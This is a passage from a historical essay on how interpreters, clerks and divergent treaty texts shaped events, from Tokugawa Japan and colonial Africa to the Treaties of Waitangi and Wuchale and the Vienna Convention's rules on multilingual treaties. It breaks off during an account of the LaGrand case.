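The shogunate also began to employ its own translators. In 1811 the Astronomical Bureau in Edo became an official office for translating foreign books, beginning with a Dutch version of a French household encyclopaedia. Baba and Ōtsuki both worked there. Officials in Edo could now have Dutch texts read without consulting the interpreters in Nagasaki.

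This did not make the flow of information easier to control. Philipp Franz von Siebold, a German physician on Dejima, visited Edo in 1826 and met scholars there. Takahashi Kageyasu of the translation office gave him detailed maps of Japan and Korea, which the government feared could help an invader. After the authorities discovered the gift in 1828, they tried Siebold and expelled him. Takahashi died in prison, and the government also punished Nagasaki interpreters who had helped Siebold. The punishments no doubt frightened others, but they were for giving secrets to a foreigner and did nothing to make translations more accurate.

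A more useful check came in 1840, when the shogunate ordered the governor of Nagasaki to send the Dutch original of each news report to Edo with the Japanese translation (Matsukata 2011, *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun*). Readers of Dutch in Edo could now notice if an interpreter had changed the wording, though they could not tell from the original what the Dutch had left out. In the same year, the Dutch began to supply a separate annual report on the Opium War between Britain and China, written in Batavia.

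### What Edo knew before Perry

On 20 July 1842 the head of the Dutch post, Pieter Bik, warned that Britain planned to send ships to force open Japanese ports once the Opium War was over. Less than six weeks later, the shogunate withdrew its order to drive foreign ships away by force and told officials to give them firewood and water instead. Matsukata thinks Bik's warning was probably the immediate cause of the change.

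The shogunate wanted other countries to know about the new order and, as Bik understood it, expected the Dutch to tell them. The Dutch colonial minister decided to say nothing until he knew more about Japanese intentions. The Dutch wanted to keep their privileged position, so the shogunate could not rely on them to pass on its messages or to bring it all the news from abroad.

In 1844 King Willem II of the Netherlands wrote directly to the shogun. His government knew that officials often altered or discarded Dutch information on its way to Edo, and it hoped to bypass those officials. The letter appeared to recommend opening the country, but Matsukata argues that its main purpose was to find out whether the shogunate wanted to. The shogunate did not, and it told the Dutch not to send any more letters.

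The separate reports later covered other countries too, and included rumours that the American commodore Matthew Perry was coming, so the government had some warning before he arrived in 1853. The University of Tokyo's *Tell us of the Opium War* (2013) notes that the interpreters had struggled with words that were new to them, such as "treaty" and "colony", and produced passages that are hard to follow. The councillors probably had a better idea of which ships might come than of what the foreigners would ask them to sign.

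It is harder to establish how carefully the senior councillors read the reports. The interpreters' records in Nagasaki survived well, but the historian Cullen points out that senior councillors took their papers with them when they left office.

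## African interpreters and clerks under colonial rule

British and French officials in colonial Africa needed interpreters to find out what was happening in their own districts. Cashmore, a former official in Kenya, writes in a review of *Intermediaries, Interpreters, And Clerks* that many early administrators lacked adequate language skills and faced a great variety of local languages. He adds that frequent postings did not help. An officer who had begun to learn one language might soon have to start on another.

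Lawrance, Osborn and Roberts's *Intermediaries, Interpreters, and Clerks* (2006) is about Africans in the lower ranks of the colonial administration, who had little official authority but often a great deal of influence. Some of these posts were attractive, and as a young man in South Africa, Nelson Mandela hoped to become an interpreter or clerk. But according to Osborn's *Interpreting Colonial Power in French Guinea* (2006), in the early years of French rule in West Africa, usually only slaves, former slaves and their descendants would work for the French.

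### A complaint about two goats

In an invented case set in about 1910, a constable takes two goats from a farmer in the north of the Gold Coast, now Ghana. The farmer speaks only the language of his village, and the British district officer speaks only English. Nobody at the station knows both, so two soldiers relay the conversation through Hausa, a language of West African trade.

1. The farmer tells his chief, who needs the constables to round up labourers for the roads. The chief advises him to wait until after the harvest.
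2. The farmer walks to the station anyway. The constable's wife meets him outside and tells him that the officer is away.
3. He comes back a week later, and a clerk wants a hen before he will put the complaint on the list.
4. At the hearing, the farmer says, "The constable took my goats." The first soldier says in Hausa, "His goats have gone."
5. The second soldier says in English, "He has lost two goats."
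6. The officer orders a search and sends the constable to carry it out.

The farmer goes home believing that he has accused the constable, and the officer believes that he has done the farmer a favour.

*The Rise of the 'Impenetrable Hedge'* (Cristofaro, 2023) documents similar behaviour in the region at almost every one of these steps. Chiefs had little power to make people work, so they asked for soldiers. Relaying messages through Hausa very often led to errors. Soldiers helped carry out an officer's orders from the moment he gave them, and officials suspected the clerks at the new station of Zuarungu of extortion. In 1910 Captain S. D. Nash, newly arrived there, wrote that an "impenetrable hedge" surrounded the district officer, and that soldiers, constables, their wives and their retainers kept complaints that implicated them out of court.

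Nash had an interest in explaining why he knew so little about his district, but evidence from an earlier trial supports his account. Asana Moshi had been a flagbearer in a cavalry unit that fought for the British. In the early 1900s he set himself up as a chief at Bolgatanga, made the people build him a fortified house, and raided nearby settlements for slaves. Witnesses to killings he committed said they had not reported them to the British because Asana claimed that a British colonel had sent him to command the district. Some of his victims eventually went straight to the chief commissioner, and the British hanged Asana in 1907.

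Nash's "hedge" resembles the "circle of iron" in the title of Osborn (2003), a study of African employees in French West Africa in the 1890s and early 1900s. The phrase refers to an interpreter and a chief in French Guinea who surrounded a French commander with lies. Cristofaro argues that the British officers faced a larger group of soldiers, clerks, interpreters and chiefs, who competed for wealth but also needed one another. Dismissing one of them would therefore do little to give an officer better access to the district.

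### Boubou Penda and Ernest Noirot

An officer's trust in one man could also isolate him. Boubou Penda started as a house servant of Ernest Noirot, a French official in Senegal, and became his interpreter. In 1897 Noirot became the first French resident of the Futa Jallon, a Muslim state in what is now Guinea. According to Osborn, Noirot told both Africans and Europeans that Boubou's words were the same as his. Anyone who asked whether an order from Boubou really came from Noirot therefore took a risk.

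In 1899 a village chief showed a junior French official named Rauch a letter, supposedly from Noirot, ordering the village to give Noirot's interpreter, Boubou, some goats. Rauch wrote to warn Noirot that Boubou was misusing his name. The warning reached Noirot without going through Boubou, but Noirot preferred to believe his interpreter. He was furious with Rauch and told him to respect Boubou.

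Boubou may even have influenced who became almamy, the ruler of the Futa Jallon. Oumarou Bademba, who lost that office in 1898, testified that he had refused to give Boubou a noblewoman named Satourou in marriage. Boubou supposedly replied that a man without fingers cannot milk a cow but can upset the calabash of milk, and promised to have Bademba deposed. Bademba also accused Boubou of later abducting Satourou and holding her at the French post for four days.

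Bademba had an obvious reason to blame Boubou for his fall. Noirot had his own reasons for removing Bademba, since two families were supposed to alternate in office and a weak successor would depend on the French. Better evidence comes from that successor, Baba Alimou, who listed the gifts he had given Boubou to win his support. He had little to gain by admitting that he had paid for his position. Another interpreter, Alioune Salifou, said he had watched Boubou, whose salary was thirty francs a month, count two sacks of gold.

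These statements come from a 1905 inquiry under a new governor, Frezouls, who wanted to remove the colony's established officials. Witnesses disagreed about whether Noirot knew of Boubou's demands or profited from them, so Boubou may have been acting on instructions in some cases. He refused to testify against Noirot and died in prison. The inquiry produced no results, Frezouls lost his post, and Noirot was back in the colonial service by 1908.

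### Wangrin and the man behind him

The most famous colonial interpreter in West Africa is Wangrin, the title character of *L'étrange destin de Wangrin* (1973), by the Malian writer Amadou Hampâté Bâ. Wangrin makes a fortune by exploiting the ignorance of French officials. Hampâté Bâ, a former colonial clerk, had known the real man since boyhood. He always insisted the book was a biography, but many readers took it for a novel.

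In *Colonialism from the Middle* (2011), Austen says his research on African clerks centres on Hampâté Bâ and Wangrin. The real man behind Wangrin used two names, Samako Niembélé at work and Samba Traoré in private life. Austen compared Hampâté Bâ's book about him with official gazettes, local archives and family memories, and found that the outline of the career is right but some of the best scenes are doubtful.

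| In the book | In other evidence |
|---|---|
| Wangrin works as a teacher and then an interpreter, and later goes into business. | The gazettes confirm the teaching and interpreting. He retired in 1924 and owned a hotel in Bobo-Dioulasso. |
| He takes over a good post from a rival interpreter. | The gazette records the handover in 1920 but mentions no quarrel. |
| The two men clash again in Bobo-Dioulasso. | The rival arrived some months after Wangrin had retired. |
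| He runs a huge cattle fraud during the First World War and goes on trial in Dakar. | Austen found no record of it. |
| A French official he has tricked pursues him from post to post. | He received regular promotions. |

Other people may have committed some of the crimes attributed to Wangrin. Bakary Kouyaté, an interpreter in the same town, lost his job in 1932 after being accused of theft and of taking bribes over the appointment of chiefs. Hampâté Bâ may also have borrowed from French colonial novels, which he knew well.

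Cristofaro credits Austen with showing that the real Wangrin was far less corrupt than the character. The promotions are evidence against a public scandal, but a gazette lists appointments and would not record a successful fraud. Austen himself acknowledged that Wangrin might have been as corrupt as his colleagues and better at hiding it. The book is therefore good evidence of how a former clerk thought an interpreter could manipulate an official, but it is weak evidence that Wangrin did so.

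### Clerks in the native courts

A clerk could change the outcome of a case without translating a word. Adewoye explains in *The Judicial System in Southern Nigeria 1854-1954* that the region's law was unwritten before British rule. Chiefs and elders usually tried to reconcile the parties, who might share a kola nut at the end. The British introduced courts that relied on written documents, and by 1897 their consular court at Old Calabar was using written summonses.

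In south-eastern Nigeria, the British gave selected local men warrants to sit as judges in "native courts". The clerk of such a court wrote the summonses and kept the record. A warrant chief who could not read could not tell whether the clerk had summoned the right person or written down the judgment the chief had given. A British officer who later reviewed the case would start from the clerk's record. A villager might therefore pay a clerk to issue a summons against an enemy or to lose a summons that had already been issued.

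Women in the Owerri and Calabar provinces rose against this system in late 1929, in what they called the Women's War. According to *Warrant Chiefs, Africa*, they destroyed ten native courts, damaged others, and attacked the houses of warrant chiefs and court staff. Colonial troops killed about fifty-five women. *Active Methods of Showing Dislike* adds that the chiefs, who already had a reputation for abuse and corruption, were going to enforce a new tax. The attacks on court staff suggest people resented the staff personally. But the women were also angry about taxes and the low price of their produce, so the revolt cannot show how often clerks had falsified anything.

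World History Commons notes that British officials called the revolt the "Aba riots". This term, which came from the officials rather than an interpreter, made an organised protest sound like a breakdown of order.

Cashmore describes an essay on a dispute over church property at Kakamega, Kenya, that lasted from 1946 to 1954. Its author studied the court record and later interviewed the people involved, so he did not have to rely on the court officials' version alone. He concluded that the officials' interests had been pivotal.

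### Collaborators, brokers or scapegoats

Historians were slow to study African interpreters and clerks. Mbayo (2008), reviewing *Intermediaries, Interpreters, and Clerks*, recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s historians of Africa were mainly interested in nationalists and armed resisters. Interpreters who had worked for the colonial government did not fit either group.

One view is that interpreters were collaborators. Mopoho, in *Perception et autoportrait de l'interprète indigène en Afrique coloniale française*, argues that they actively took part in dominating and exploiting other Africans, although European officers distrusted them. Men like Asana and Boubou fit this description. Lance Corporal Bayoro Grunshi defended the looting of cattle after a 1916 uprising at Bongo, in the northern Gold Coast, by saying that a father who sends his son to collect groundnuts "expects you to take some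 for yourself".

Osborn and Cristofaro put more emphasis on the intermediaries' own aims. Intermediaries could use a European's authority to settle a quarrel, gain a title or make money, regardless of what the European wanted. In *Conflicts of Colonialism*, Roberts traces the extreme case of Mademba Sèye, a telegraph clerk from Senegal whose French patrons helped him become a king. Austen describes clerks as gatekeepers or brokers, "honest or not". Some may have used their position to protect people. Cashmore quotes a clerk in French West Africa who wrote that employees could sometimes stop "ill-intentioned administrators" from achieving their goals. He was describing his own profession, so his account deserves the same caution as an official's complaint about it.

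Africans also took the blame for what Europeans did. The 1905 inquiry began because whole villages were leaving the Futa Jallon. Osborn reports that a main cause was the extravagance of Noirot's successor, Georges Hubert, who toured with an enormous retinue and made Africans and French officials pay for celebrations when his children were born. Similarly, after troops destroyed compounds and seized cattle at Bongo, Governor Hugh Clifford accused the British officers of "inhumanity" and of punishing people without investigating.

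"Broker" is probably the best general description because it covers both predatory and protective interpreters. But it can make the relationship sound too much like ordinary business. Villagers usually could not choose another broker, and soldiers backed the ones they had.

### Why the checks often failed

Colonial governments tried moving officials around. An official who stayed for years might become as attached to his interpreter as Noirot was to Boubou, but a newcomer knew nobody and had to believe what his staff told him. According to a 1913 report from the northern Gold Coast, would-be chiefs and interpreters took full advantage of temporary officers. The British there gradually reduced transfers. In Guinea, by contrast, French rules ended partnerships as long and close as Noirot and Boubou's, but Osborn warns that interpreters did not lose their influence as a result.

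Learning the language was a more direct remedy. In 1929 the colonial secretary, Leo Amery, told Parliament that he had approved revised rules to encourage officers in Africa to study local languages (Hansard 1929). By 1955, according to Hansard (1955), administrative officers in most territories had to become proficient in a local language before the government confirmed their appointments. They had to pass further tests to reach certain points on the salary scale and could earn bonuses for additional languages.

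An officer who knew even a little of the language might notice when his interpreter shortened a long answer. But proficiency in one language was no help in a village that spoke another, so frequent transfers could make a hard-won qualification useless. Officers also received a bonus for passing a language examination, whether or not they then spoke to villagers without an interpreter.

Dismissing an interpreter seldom changed much while officers still needed one. In 1913 the British removed Salifu Frafra, the court interpreter at Zuarungu, for taking bribes, interpreting falsely and influencing the choice of chiefs. Bassana Moshi took charge of interpreting in the district the next year, and by 1916 he too was implicated in bribery over the election of a chief. He kept his position, and in 1933 he asked for permission to keep a carbine because people were still threatening him.

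Choosing an interpreter from outside the constabulary could also fail. In 1910 officers in the same region picked a young man, but he resigned, apparently because soldiers had blackmailed him and brought false charges against him. The administration had more success with Bali Cypriani, whom it hired as a clerk in 1915. Catholic missionaries had educated him, and in return he had taught them local languages. According to Cristofaro, he was the first person outside the constabulary to provide officers with reliable interpretation into English.

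Other informants could expose an interpreter if an official was willing to listen. Camille Guy, a senior French official, recalled in 1922 that an interpreter had falsified witnesses' statements in a case Guy was investigating. Guy's household servant told him, so he avoided what he called a "monstrous" miscarriage of justice. Officials could not count on such warnings, and a servant might have had his own quarrel with the interpreter.

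British officials in south-eastern Nigeria were less willing to listen after nearly two hundred people died in the "man-leopard murders" of 1946–48. According to Cashmore's summary of David Pratten's study, Usen Udo Usen, an interpreter and district clerk, played a key part in persuading the authorities that members of a traditional cult were killing people and disguising the deaths as leopard attacks. The courts convicted seventy-seven men, and the government executed them. A new district officer had doubts and organised a leopard hunt, which convinced him that the killers were leopards, but his superiors quickly removed him. The hunt had given the government good reason to look at the evidence again, though it could not prove that every conviction was wrong.

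## Treaties that promised different things in different languages

Villagers in the colonial courts depended on a record that often only the clerk could read. Although a treaty in two languages should be safer, because each side has a signed version it can read, both sides may leave satisfied after agreeing to different things if neither can read the other's version.

Two versions of a treaty, like a spoken message and its translation, can differ because one language lacks a word or because the translator has an interest in the result. Hurried negotiators may also change one version and forget to change the other, or one side may make spoken promises that it leaves out of the document.

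### An overnight translation at Waitangi

Captain William Hobson reached New Zealand in January 1840 to obtain Māori chiefs' consent to British sovereignty. The Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti The Declaration and the Treaty* (2014) describes how he and his officials put the treaty together in a few days. He seems to have dictated a first draft aboard ship. James Busby, the British government's representative, thought it inadequate and added a guarantee of Māori land. At four in the afternoon on 4 February, Hobson took the English draft to Henry Williams, the senior Anglican missionary in the area. He wanted a Māori version to read to the chiefs at ten the next morning.

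Williams had lived among Māori for sixteen years, and his son Edward, who had grown up speaking the local dialect, helped him translate. According to the Williams Museum, missionaries with more translating experience were days or weeks away. Williams also had an interest in the result. In January the Bishop of Australia, William Broughton, had urged him to persuade the chiefs to surrender their sovereignty, which would bring the missionaries under Broughton's authority.

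Busby checked the translation in the morning and changed one word. According to Williams's son-in-law, someone altered the Māori text during that day's debate, and another missionary wrote out a clean copy for the chiefs to sign on 6 February. The alteration may have been Busby's single word. But some Māori claimants told the Tribunal that the first version had asked the chiefs to give up their *mana*, or authority, and that they had refused. Williams's original has disappeared, so nobody can check either account against it.

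The English wording is uncertain too. Hobson sent his superiors four English copies with different preambles, two dated 5 February and two dated 6 February. One copy omitted forests and fisheries from the guarantee of property.

Between 43 and 46 chiefs signed the Māori text at Waitangi. Hobson's government then sent copies around the country. 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024) reports that more than 500 chiefs signed in Māori and about 40 in English, and that only one of the nine copies was in English. Te Papa, the national museum, puts the number who signed the English text at 39. They signed at Waikato Heads and Manukau in March and April.

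### Sovereignty, kawanatanga and rangatiratanga

The Waitangi Tribunal's *English text* gives both the English and Māori versions of the Treaty of Waitangi, with a modern translation of the Māori by Hugh Kawharu, a former Tribunal member.

| Subject | English text | Māori text | Kawharu's translation of the Māori |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs give the Queen (article 1) | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | "te Kawanatanga katoa o o ratou wenua" | "the complete government over their land" |
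| What the Queen guarantees (article 2) | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of lands, forests, fisheries and other property | "te tino rangatiratanga" over lands, villages and "taonga katoa" | "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" over lands, villages and all their treasures |
| Sales of land (article 2) | The Crown has "the exclusive right of Preemption" | "te hokonga" of land that the owner is willing to part with | The chiefs "will sell land to the Queen" at an agreed price |

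The sovereignty Britain meant to acquire included the power to make and enforce law over everyone in New Zealand. NZHistory, a government website, explains that Māori had no direct equivalent, because each chief had authority over his own area and nobody ruled the whole country. Williams translated sovereignty as *kawanatanga*, a missionary word for government that Māori knew from the Bible and from the *kawana*, or governor, of New South Wales. Kawharu thinks the chiefs could not have understood the word to mean sovereignty, because nothing in their experience corresponded to it.

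*Tino rangatiratanga* means complete chieftainship, from *rangatira*, a chief. Northern chiefs had used *rangatiratanga* in their 1835 declaration of independence. A chief could therefore understand that the Queen would have a governor and he would keep his independence, while an English reader would understand that the Queen would rule and the chiefs would keep their property.

The clause on land sales also changed in translation. The English text allowed landowners to sell only to the Crown, but Kawharu's translation of the Māori text has no equivalent of "exclusive". A chief named Hara, who had signed, later insisted that he could "do what I like with my own".

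The closing statements also differ. The English says the chiefs have "been made fully to understand the Provisions" of the treaty, while Kawharu's translation of the Māori says they have "seen the shape of these words".

### Whether the chiefs gave up sovereignty

For more than a century, New Zealand's lawyers relied mainly on the English text. Parliament first put the treaty's wording into an Act in 1960, but printed only the English. It added the Māori version in 1975, with copying errors that it did not correct until 1985.

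The historian Ruth Ross changed the debate in *Te Tiriti o Waitangi* (1972) by arguing that if either text was authoritative, it was the Māori one, which almost all the chiefs had signed. She thought that *kawanatanga* was too weak a translation of "sovereignty", that Williams should have used *mana*, and that his failure to do so was "no accidental oversight". She saw the several English versions as a sign of carelessness or cynicism in the whole process.

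Wyatt (2026), in *One Faith, One Love, One Law*, objects that Ross did not speak Māori and ignored what Williams himself said. Williams later told the Bishop of New Zealand that he had "no doubt" the chiefs knew they were surrendering "the Government of the country" to the Queen. This is weaker evidence than Wyatt suggests, because Williams was answering a question about his own conduct and "government" is the milder term that Ross complained about. Still, Māori had no exact word for sovereignty, so it is hard to prove that Williams meant to deceive anyone.

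The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, went further than Ross. It announced in *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) that the chiefs who signed that month had not given up authority to make and enforce law over their own people. It relied on both the text and what the British had told the chiefs. Hobson and his agents had described a governor who would control British subjects and protect Māori. The chiefs sought assurances that he would be their equal, and signed on that basis. The Tribunal held that the British, who drafted and explained the treaty, had to make their intentions clear. Its finding covers only the three February signings and leaves open how the Crown later acquired the sovereignty it now exercises. According to the NZ Herald, earlier Tribunal reports had said that Māori did cede sovereignty.

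Ned Fletcher, a lawyer and historian, argues that the two texts agree. He told E-Tangata that Ross and others had assumed sovereignty must be absolute, but British officials in 1840 often combined it with native self-government. They wanted control over settlers, foreign affairs, trade and disputes between the races, and expected Māori to manage their own affairs otherwise. When people later asked Busby and Williams what the treaty meant, they translated the Māori text into English and emphasised the guarantee of chieftainship. Both men had helped to write the treaty, so they were not independent witnesses, but they evidently saw no conflict between this guarantee and the English text.

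Wyatt also thinks *kawanatanga* was a faithful translation, but for almost the opposite reason. In her view, the British always intended one government for everybody, and *rangatiratanga* protected only the chiefs' control of tribal land. She and Fletcher both cite William Martin, the first chief justice. Fletcher reads him as saying that *rangatiratanga* limited sovereignty, while Wyatt quotes his later statement that the guarantee was "a simple right of property" and had nothing to do with government.

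She adds evidence that some chiefs expected the governor to have power over them. At Waitangi, a chief named Te Kemara said he feared that the new authorities might hang him, but he spoke before the signing, so his fear shows what he wanted assurances about, not what he accepted. Hara later helped a British officer collect signatures elsewhere, and drew a diagram with the Queen above the chiefs. This is stronger evidence, though it shows only how one man explained the treaty after Waitangi. A British official reported in 1842 that the signatories expected interference in serious matters such as war and murder, but otherwise expected to keep their own customs. This implies more authority over Māori than the Tribunal allows, but much less than Britain later claimed.

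Fletcher acknowledges that he did not study the Māori text or how the chiefs understood it. His argument therefore cannot refute the Tribunal's, and the two are close on the main point, since both conclude that Māori were to go on governing themselves. If he is right, the translation was less at fault than later governments, which read "sovereignty" more broadly than the drafters had intended.

### The Treaty Principles Bill and the review that followed

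Many New Zealand laws refer to "the principles of the Treaty" without choosing between its texts. Fletcher suspects this was a way round the texts' apparent disagreement. The Treaty Principles Bill, promoted by the small ACT party, would have defined those principles in statute. People making submissions on the bill repeatedly cited the Tribunal's 2014 finding. Parliament voted the bill down in April 2025.

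The government was also reviewing these references under an agreement between two of its parties, National and New Zealand First. According to RNZ's *‘As damaging as the Treaty Principles Bill’* (2026), ministers proposed to repeal the references in five Acts and to require officials under other Acts only to "take into account" the treaty. Some existing laws require officials to "give effect to" it. Ministers also wanted future provisions to name both "the Treaty of Waitangi" and "te Tiriti o Waitangi". This would acknowledge the two texts but not settle what happens if they differ.

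At the end of July 2026, the Tribunal called the plan "a significant constitutional regression". Its recommendations are not binding, and Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty Clause Review* (2026) reports that ministers refused to stop. Paul Goldsmith, the minister in charge, had said in May that there was no time to pass the changes before the election. But in mid-September, Tukaki's *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (2026) reported three new bills aimed at treaty references, as the government hurried legislation through Parliament.

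### Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale

Menelik II of Ethiopia signed a treaty with Italy at Wuchale on 2 May 1889. Under the Amharic version of article 17, he could use the Italian government for his dealings with other powers. In the Italian version he consented to do so, which Italy treated as an obligation. Italy then claimed that Ethiopia had become its protectorate, a state whose foreign relations another state controls.

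The Italian envoy, Count Pietro Antonelli, had brought a draft from Rome. Giglio (1964), in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli*, argues that Italy did not originally intend to establish a protectorate, but wanted to be Menelik's *portalettere*, or postman, and so have more influence than its rivals. Menelik refused to be bound, and he and Antonelli agreed that the article should give him only an option. The Amharic text recorded this correctly, but Antonelli left the Italian as it was, because he cared more about spoken agreements than written ones. If Giglio is right, whoever interpreted between the two men did the job well, since Antonelli understood Menelik's refusal and the Amharic text reflected their compromise.

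Giglio blames the trouble on the Italian prime minister, Francesco Crispi. In October 1889, against Antonelli's advice, Crispi notified the powers that had signed the 1885 Berlin agreement on European claims in Africa. Early in 1890, according to TheCollector's *Treaty of Wuchale*, Menelik wrote to Western leaders to announce his accession and learned from their replies that he was supposed to go through Italy.

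Rubenson (1964), in *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichale Treaty*, treats the discrepancy as central to the conflict. He also published the treaty and its drafts in both languages, in a book whose subtitle, *The Attempt to Establish a Protectorate Over Ethiopia*, suggests a plan rather than an oversight. Giglio argued that, despite the defects of article 17, a protectorate existed in law from 1889 because other powers had acknowledged Crispi's notice. Rubenson replied in 1966 that this was untenable.

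The two historians' disagreement about intent depends partly on Antonelli. Rome had authorised him to change the article or even drop it, so he had no great need to trick Menelik. But he signed a treaty whose article 19 declared that the two versions agreed perfectly and had equal authority. If Antonelli remembered what he had conceded, he knew that this was false. He may have forgotten, but that seems unlikely because he had negotiated the point himself. Crispi's decision to use the Italian wording, by contrast, was certainly deliberate.

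Menelik rejected Italian protection and diplomacy failed. His army defeated the Italians at Adwa in 1896, and Italy then recognised Ethiopia's absolute independence.

### The "Dosografa" church

A smaller error in the Treaty of Küçük Kaynarca, which ended a six-year war between Russia and the Ottoman Empire in 1774, helped Russia make a much larger claim. The treaty allowed the victorious Russians to build a church in Istanbul, and let their ambassador protect it and speak for it at the Porte. The Turkish version of article 14 calls it the "Dosografa" church. In *The Church of "Dosografa" in the Treaty of Küçük Kaynarca*, Davison uses archival records to trace the mistake to a single miswritten letter, and argues that it seriously harmed the Ottomans.

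Russia later used the clause to claim a right to protect Orthodox Christians in the empire. Many historians have accepted that this article, together with article 7 on the protection of Christianity, gave Russia such a role. Some have repeated an old judgment that the treaty showed "Russian skill and Turkish imbecility", but a copying error required no Russian skill. The garbled name explains only part of what followed, because a right to speak for one church is much narrower than a right to speak for millions of the sultan's subjects. Russia pressed the wider claim in 1853, and the Crimean War began.

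### Spoken promises to Lobengula

In 1888 Charles Rudd, a business associate of Cecil Rhodes, obtained a mining concession from Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe. According to Hansard, a British minister said in February 1889 that the grant purported to cover all Lobengula's lands except one district, in return for an annual payment, 1,000 rifles and 100,000 rounds of ammunition. Charles Helm, a missionary, interpreted. In a certificate reproduced by South African History Online, he stated that he had "fully interpreted and explained" the document to Lobengula and his council.

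Hansard records that in April 1889 a member of Parliament asked whether Lobengula had denied knowingly signing the concession and had blamed the missionary for interpreting it wrongly. The question does not prove that Lobengula said this, but Helm, the missionary, himself described a serious gap between the document and the negotiations. As quoted in Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Land and the British South Africa Company*, he said Rudd had promised to bring no more than ten white men to work in the country, not to dig near towns, and to obey Lobengula's laws. The written grant included none of these promises.

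Helm is believable on this point because the admission made his own certificate look misleading. His two statements are also compatible. He may have interpreted every word of both the document and the promises, leaving Lobengula to think that both were part of the bargain. Only the document was useful to Rhodes's investors, who transferred the concession to a new company in May 1889. By then Lobengula had realised that he could not enforce the promises. In 1893 Rhodes's British South Africa Company conquered his kingdom.

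### Whether accurate texts would have prevented the conflicts

| Agreement | Was the difference deliberate? | Who gained? | Would a faithful text have prevented the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küçük Kaynarca | Probably not | Russia | Unlikely |
| Waitangi | Unproven | Britain and its settlers | Possibly, if the chiefs had then refused to sign |
| Wuchale | Disputed, though Italy exploited it deliberately | Italy, until 1896 | Possibly, but Italy might have found another pretext |
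| Rudd Concession | Probably | Rhodes and his partners | Unlikely |

An exact translation at Waitangi would have helped the chiefs mainly by giving them a better reason to refuse the treaty. It could not have stopped the settlers, who outnumbered Māori by 1858 and wanted their land. Lobengula needed the promises in writing more than he needed a better interpreter, and even a written limit of ten men would have worked only if someone had been willing to enforce it against Rhodes. Menelik had both an accurate text in his own language and an army that could defeat Italy's.

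## How international law resolves differences between treaty texts

The Treaty of Wuchale gave its two versions equal authority but included no rule for resolving differences between them. Modern treaty law has a procedure for this, which starts by determining which versions are authoritative.

An authentic text is a language version of a treaty that the parties have agreed is legally authoritative. They authenticate it, usually by signing or initialling it, to fix its wording. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main international agreement on how treaties work, separates authenticating a text from negotiating it or agreeing to be bound by it. An official translation is a version that a government publishes so that its own officials and citizens can read the treaty. Even an accurate translation does not bind the other party.

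*Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties* (Hansen-Lohrey, 2025) cites a 2009 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over a treaty that was authentic only in Spanish. The treaty let Costa Rica navigate a border river *con objetos de comercio*, which Nicaragua translated as "with articles of trade" and Costa Rica as "for the purposes of commerce". Under Nicaragua's reading, Costa Rica had no right to carry tourists on the river. The judges, who worked in English and French, had to decide what the Spanish meant, and they agreed with Costa Rica.

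### Latin at Nerchinsk and English at Tianjin

Russia and Qing China used Latin as a neutral language when they made peace at Nerchinsk in 1689, after decades of frontier skirmishes. Two Jesuits, Jean-François Gerbillon and Tomé Pereira, came with the Qing delegation and negotiated with the Russians' Polish interpreter. According to The China Project's *The ‘near miracle’ that was China’s first modern treaty* (2023), both sides trusted the Jesuits more than they trusted each other. But the Jesuits were working for the Qing, so the Russians' own interpreter probably protected them more than the neutral language did.

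The ambassadors at Nerchinsk signed and sealed copies of the treaty in Russian, Manchu and Latin (Presidential Library, *The Treaty of Nerchinsk, the first treaty between Russia and China*). Both governments treated the Latin as the agreed version, and the Qing only later made a Chinese text, from the Manchu (Chia 2025, *Language Translation and the Treaty of Nerchinsk*). According to the Leiden Special Collections Blog's *Tsar and Khan in black and white*, the Russian, Manchu and Latin versions differ considerably in content and length. An official in Beijing who read only Chinese was therefore reading a translation of the Manchu text, which did not match the agreed Latin.

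Britain took a simpler approach in its 1858 Treaty of Tianjin with China, which was written in English and Chinese. The two countries signed it after British and French forces had captured the forts guarding the city. Article 50, in HK Historical Laws' *Treaty of Tientsin* (1912), provides that if the two texts differ, the British government will hold the English sense to be correct. The same rule applied to later official letters from British diplomats, who would write in English and attach a Chinese version only "for the present".

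A prevailing-language clause makes one language version of a treaty decisive when the versions differ. It settles disputes over wording quickly, but it doesn't help people who cannot read that language. Such a clause in the Treaty of Waitangi would have made the English text decisive and left the Māori chiefs just as poorly informed. The clause is fairer when both sides have good readers of the prevailing language, or when it is neither side's own language.

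### Article 33 in order

Many treaties have several authentic texts and no prevailing one. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention deals with these in four paragraphs, which a court can apply as a series of steps:

1. **Identify the authentic texts.** Each has equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails (paragraph 1). Any other version counts as authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree (paragraph 2).
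2. **Presume that the terms mean the same in every authentic text** (paragraph 3).
3. **If a comparison shows a difference, try to remove it by ordinary interpretation** (paragraph 4). Article 31 requires good faith and looks to the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 allows the use of drafting records and other outside material, for example when the meaning is still obscure or the result is absurd.
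4. **If the difference remains, adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts**, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose (also paragraph 4).

If the parties have chosen a prevailing text, it settles the difference and the court does not need to reconcile anything.

Scholars disagree about how soon to compare the texts. Under the presumption in paragraph 3, a lawyer can usually read only one version. Hansen-Lohrey reports that Mala Tabory would consult others only when the first is unclear, while Oliver Dörr thinks an interpreter must compare them all. Christopher Kuner objects to the presumption itself because he expects differences to be "the rule rather than the exception". His objection is serious because a sentence can be clear in one language and still differ from its counterpart in another. But comparing every word of a treaty in five or six languages would be very slow,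 and Kuner suggests consulting two or three texts for routine work.

### The LaGrand brothers

Arizona sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for murder. The authorities had not promptly told them that they could contact their consulate. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999 and planned to execute Walter on 3 March. Germany sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on 2 March. The next day the court indicated provisional measures, which are meant to protect the parties' rights until it gives judgment. It said the United States should take "all measures at its disposal" to keep Walter alive.

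The State Department forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment. The US Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding, and Arizona executed Walter that day.

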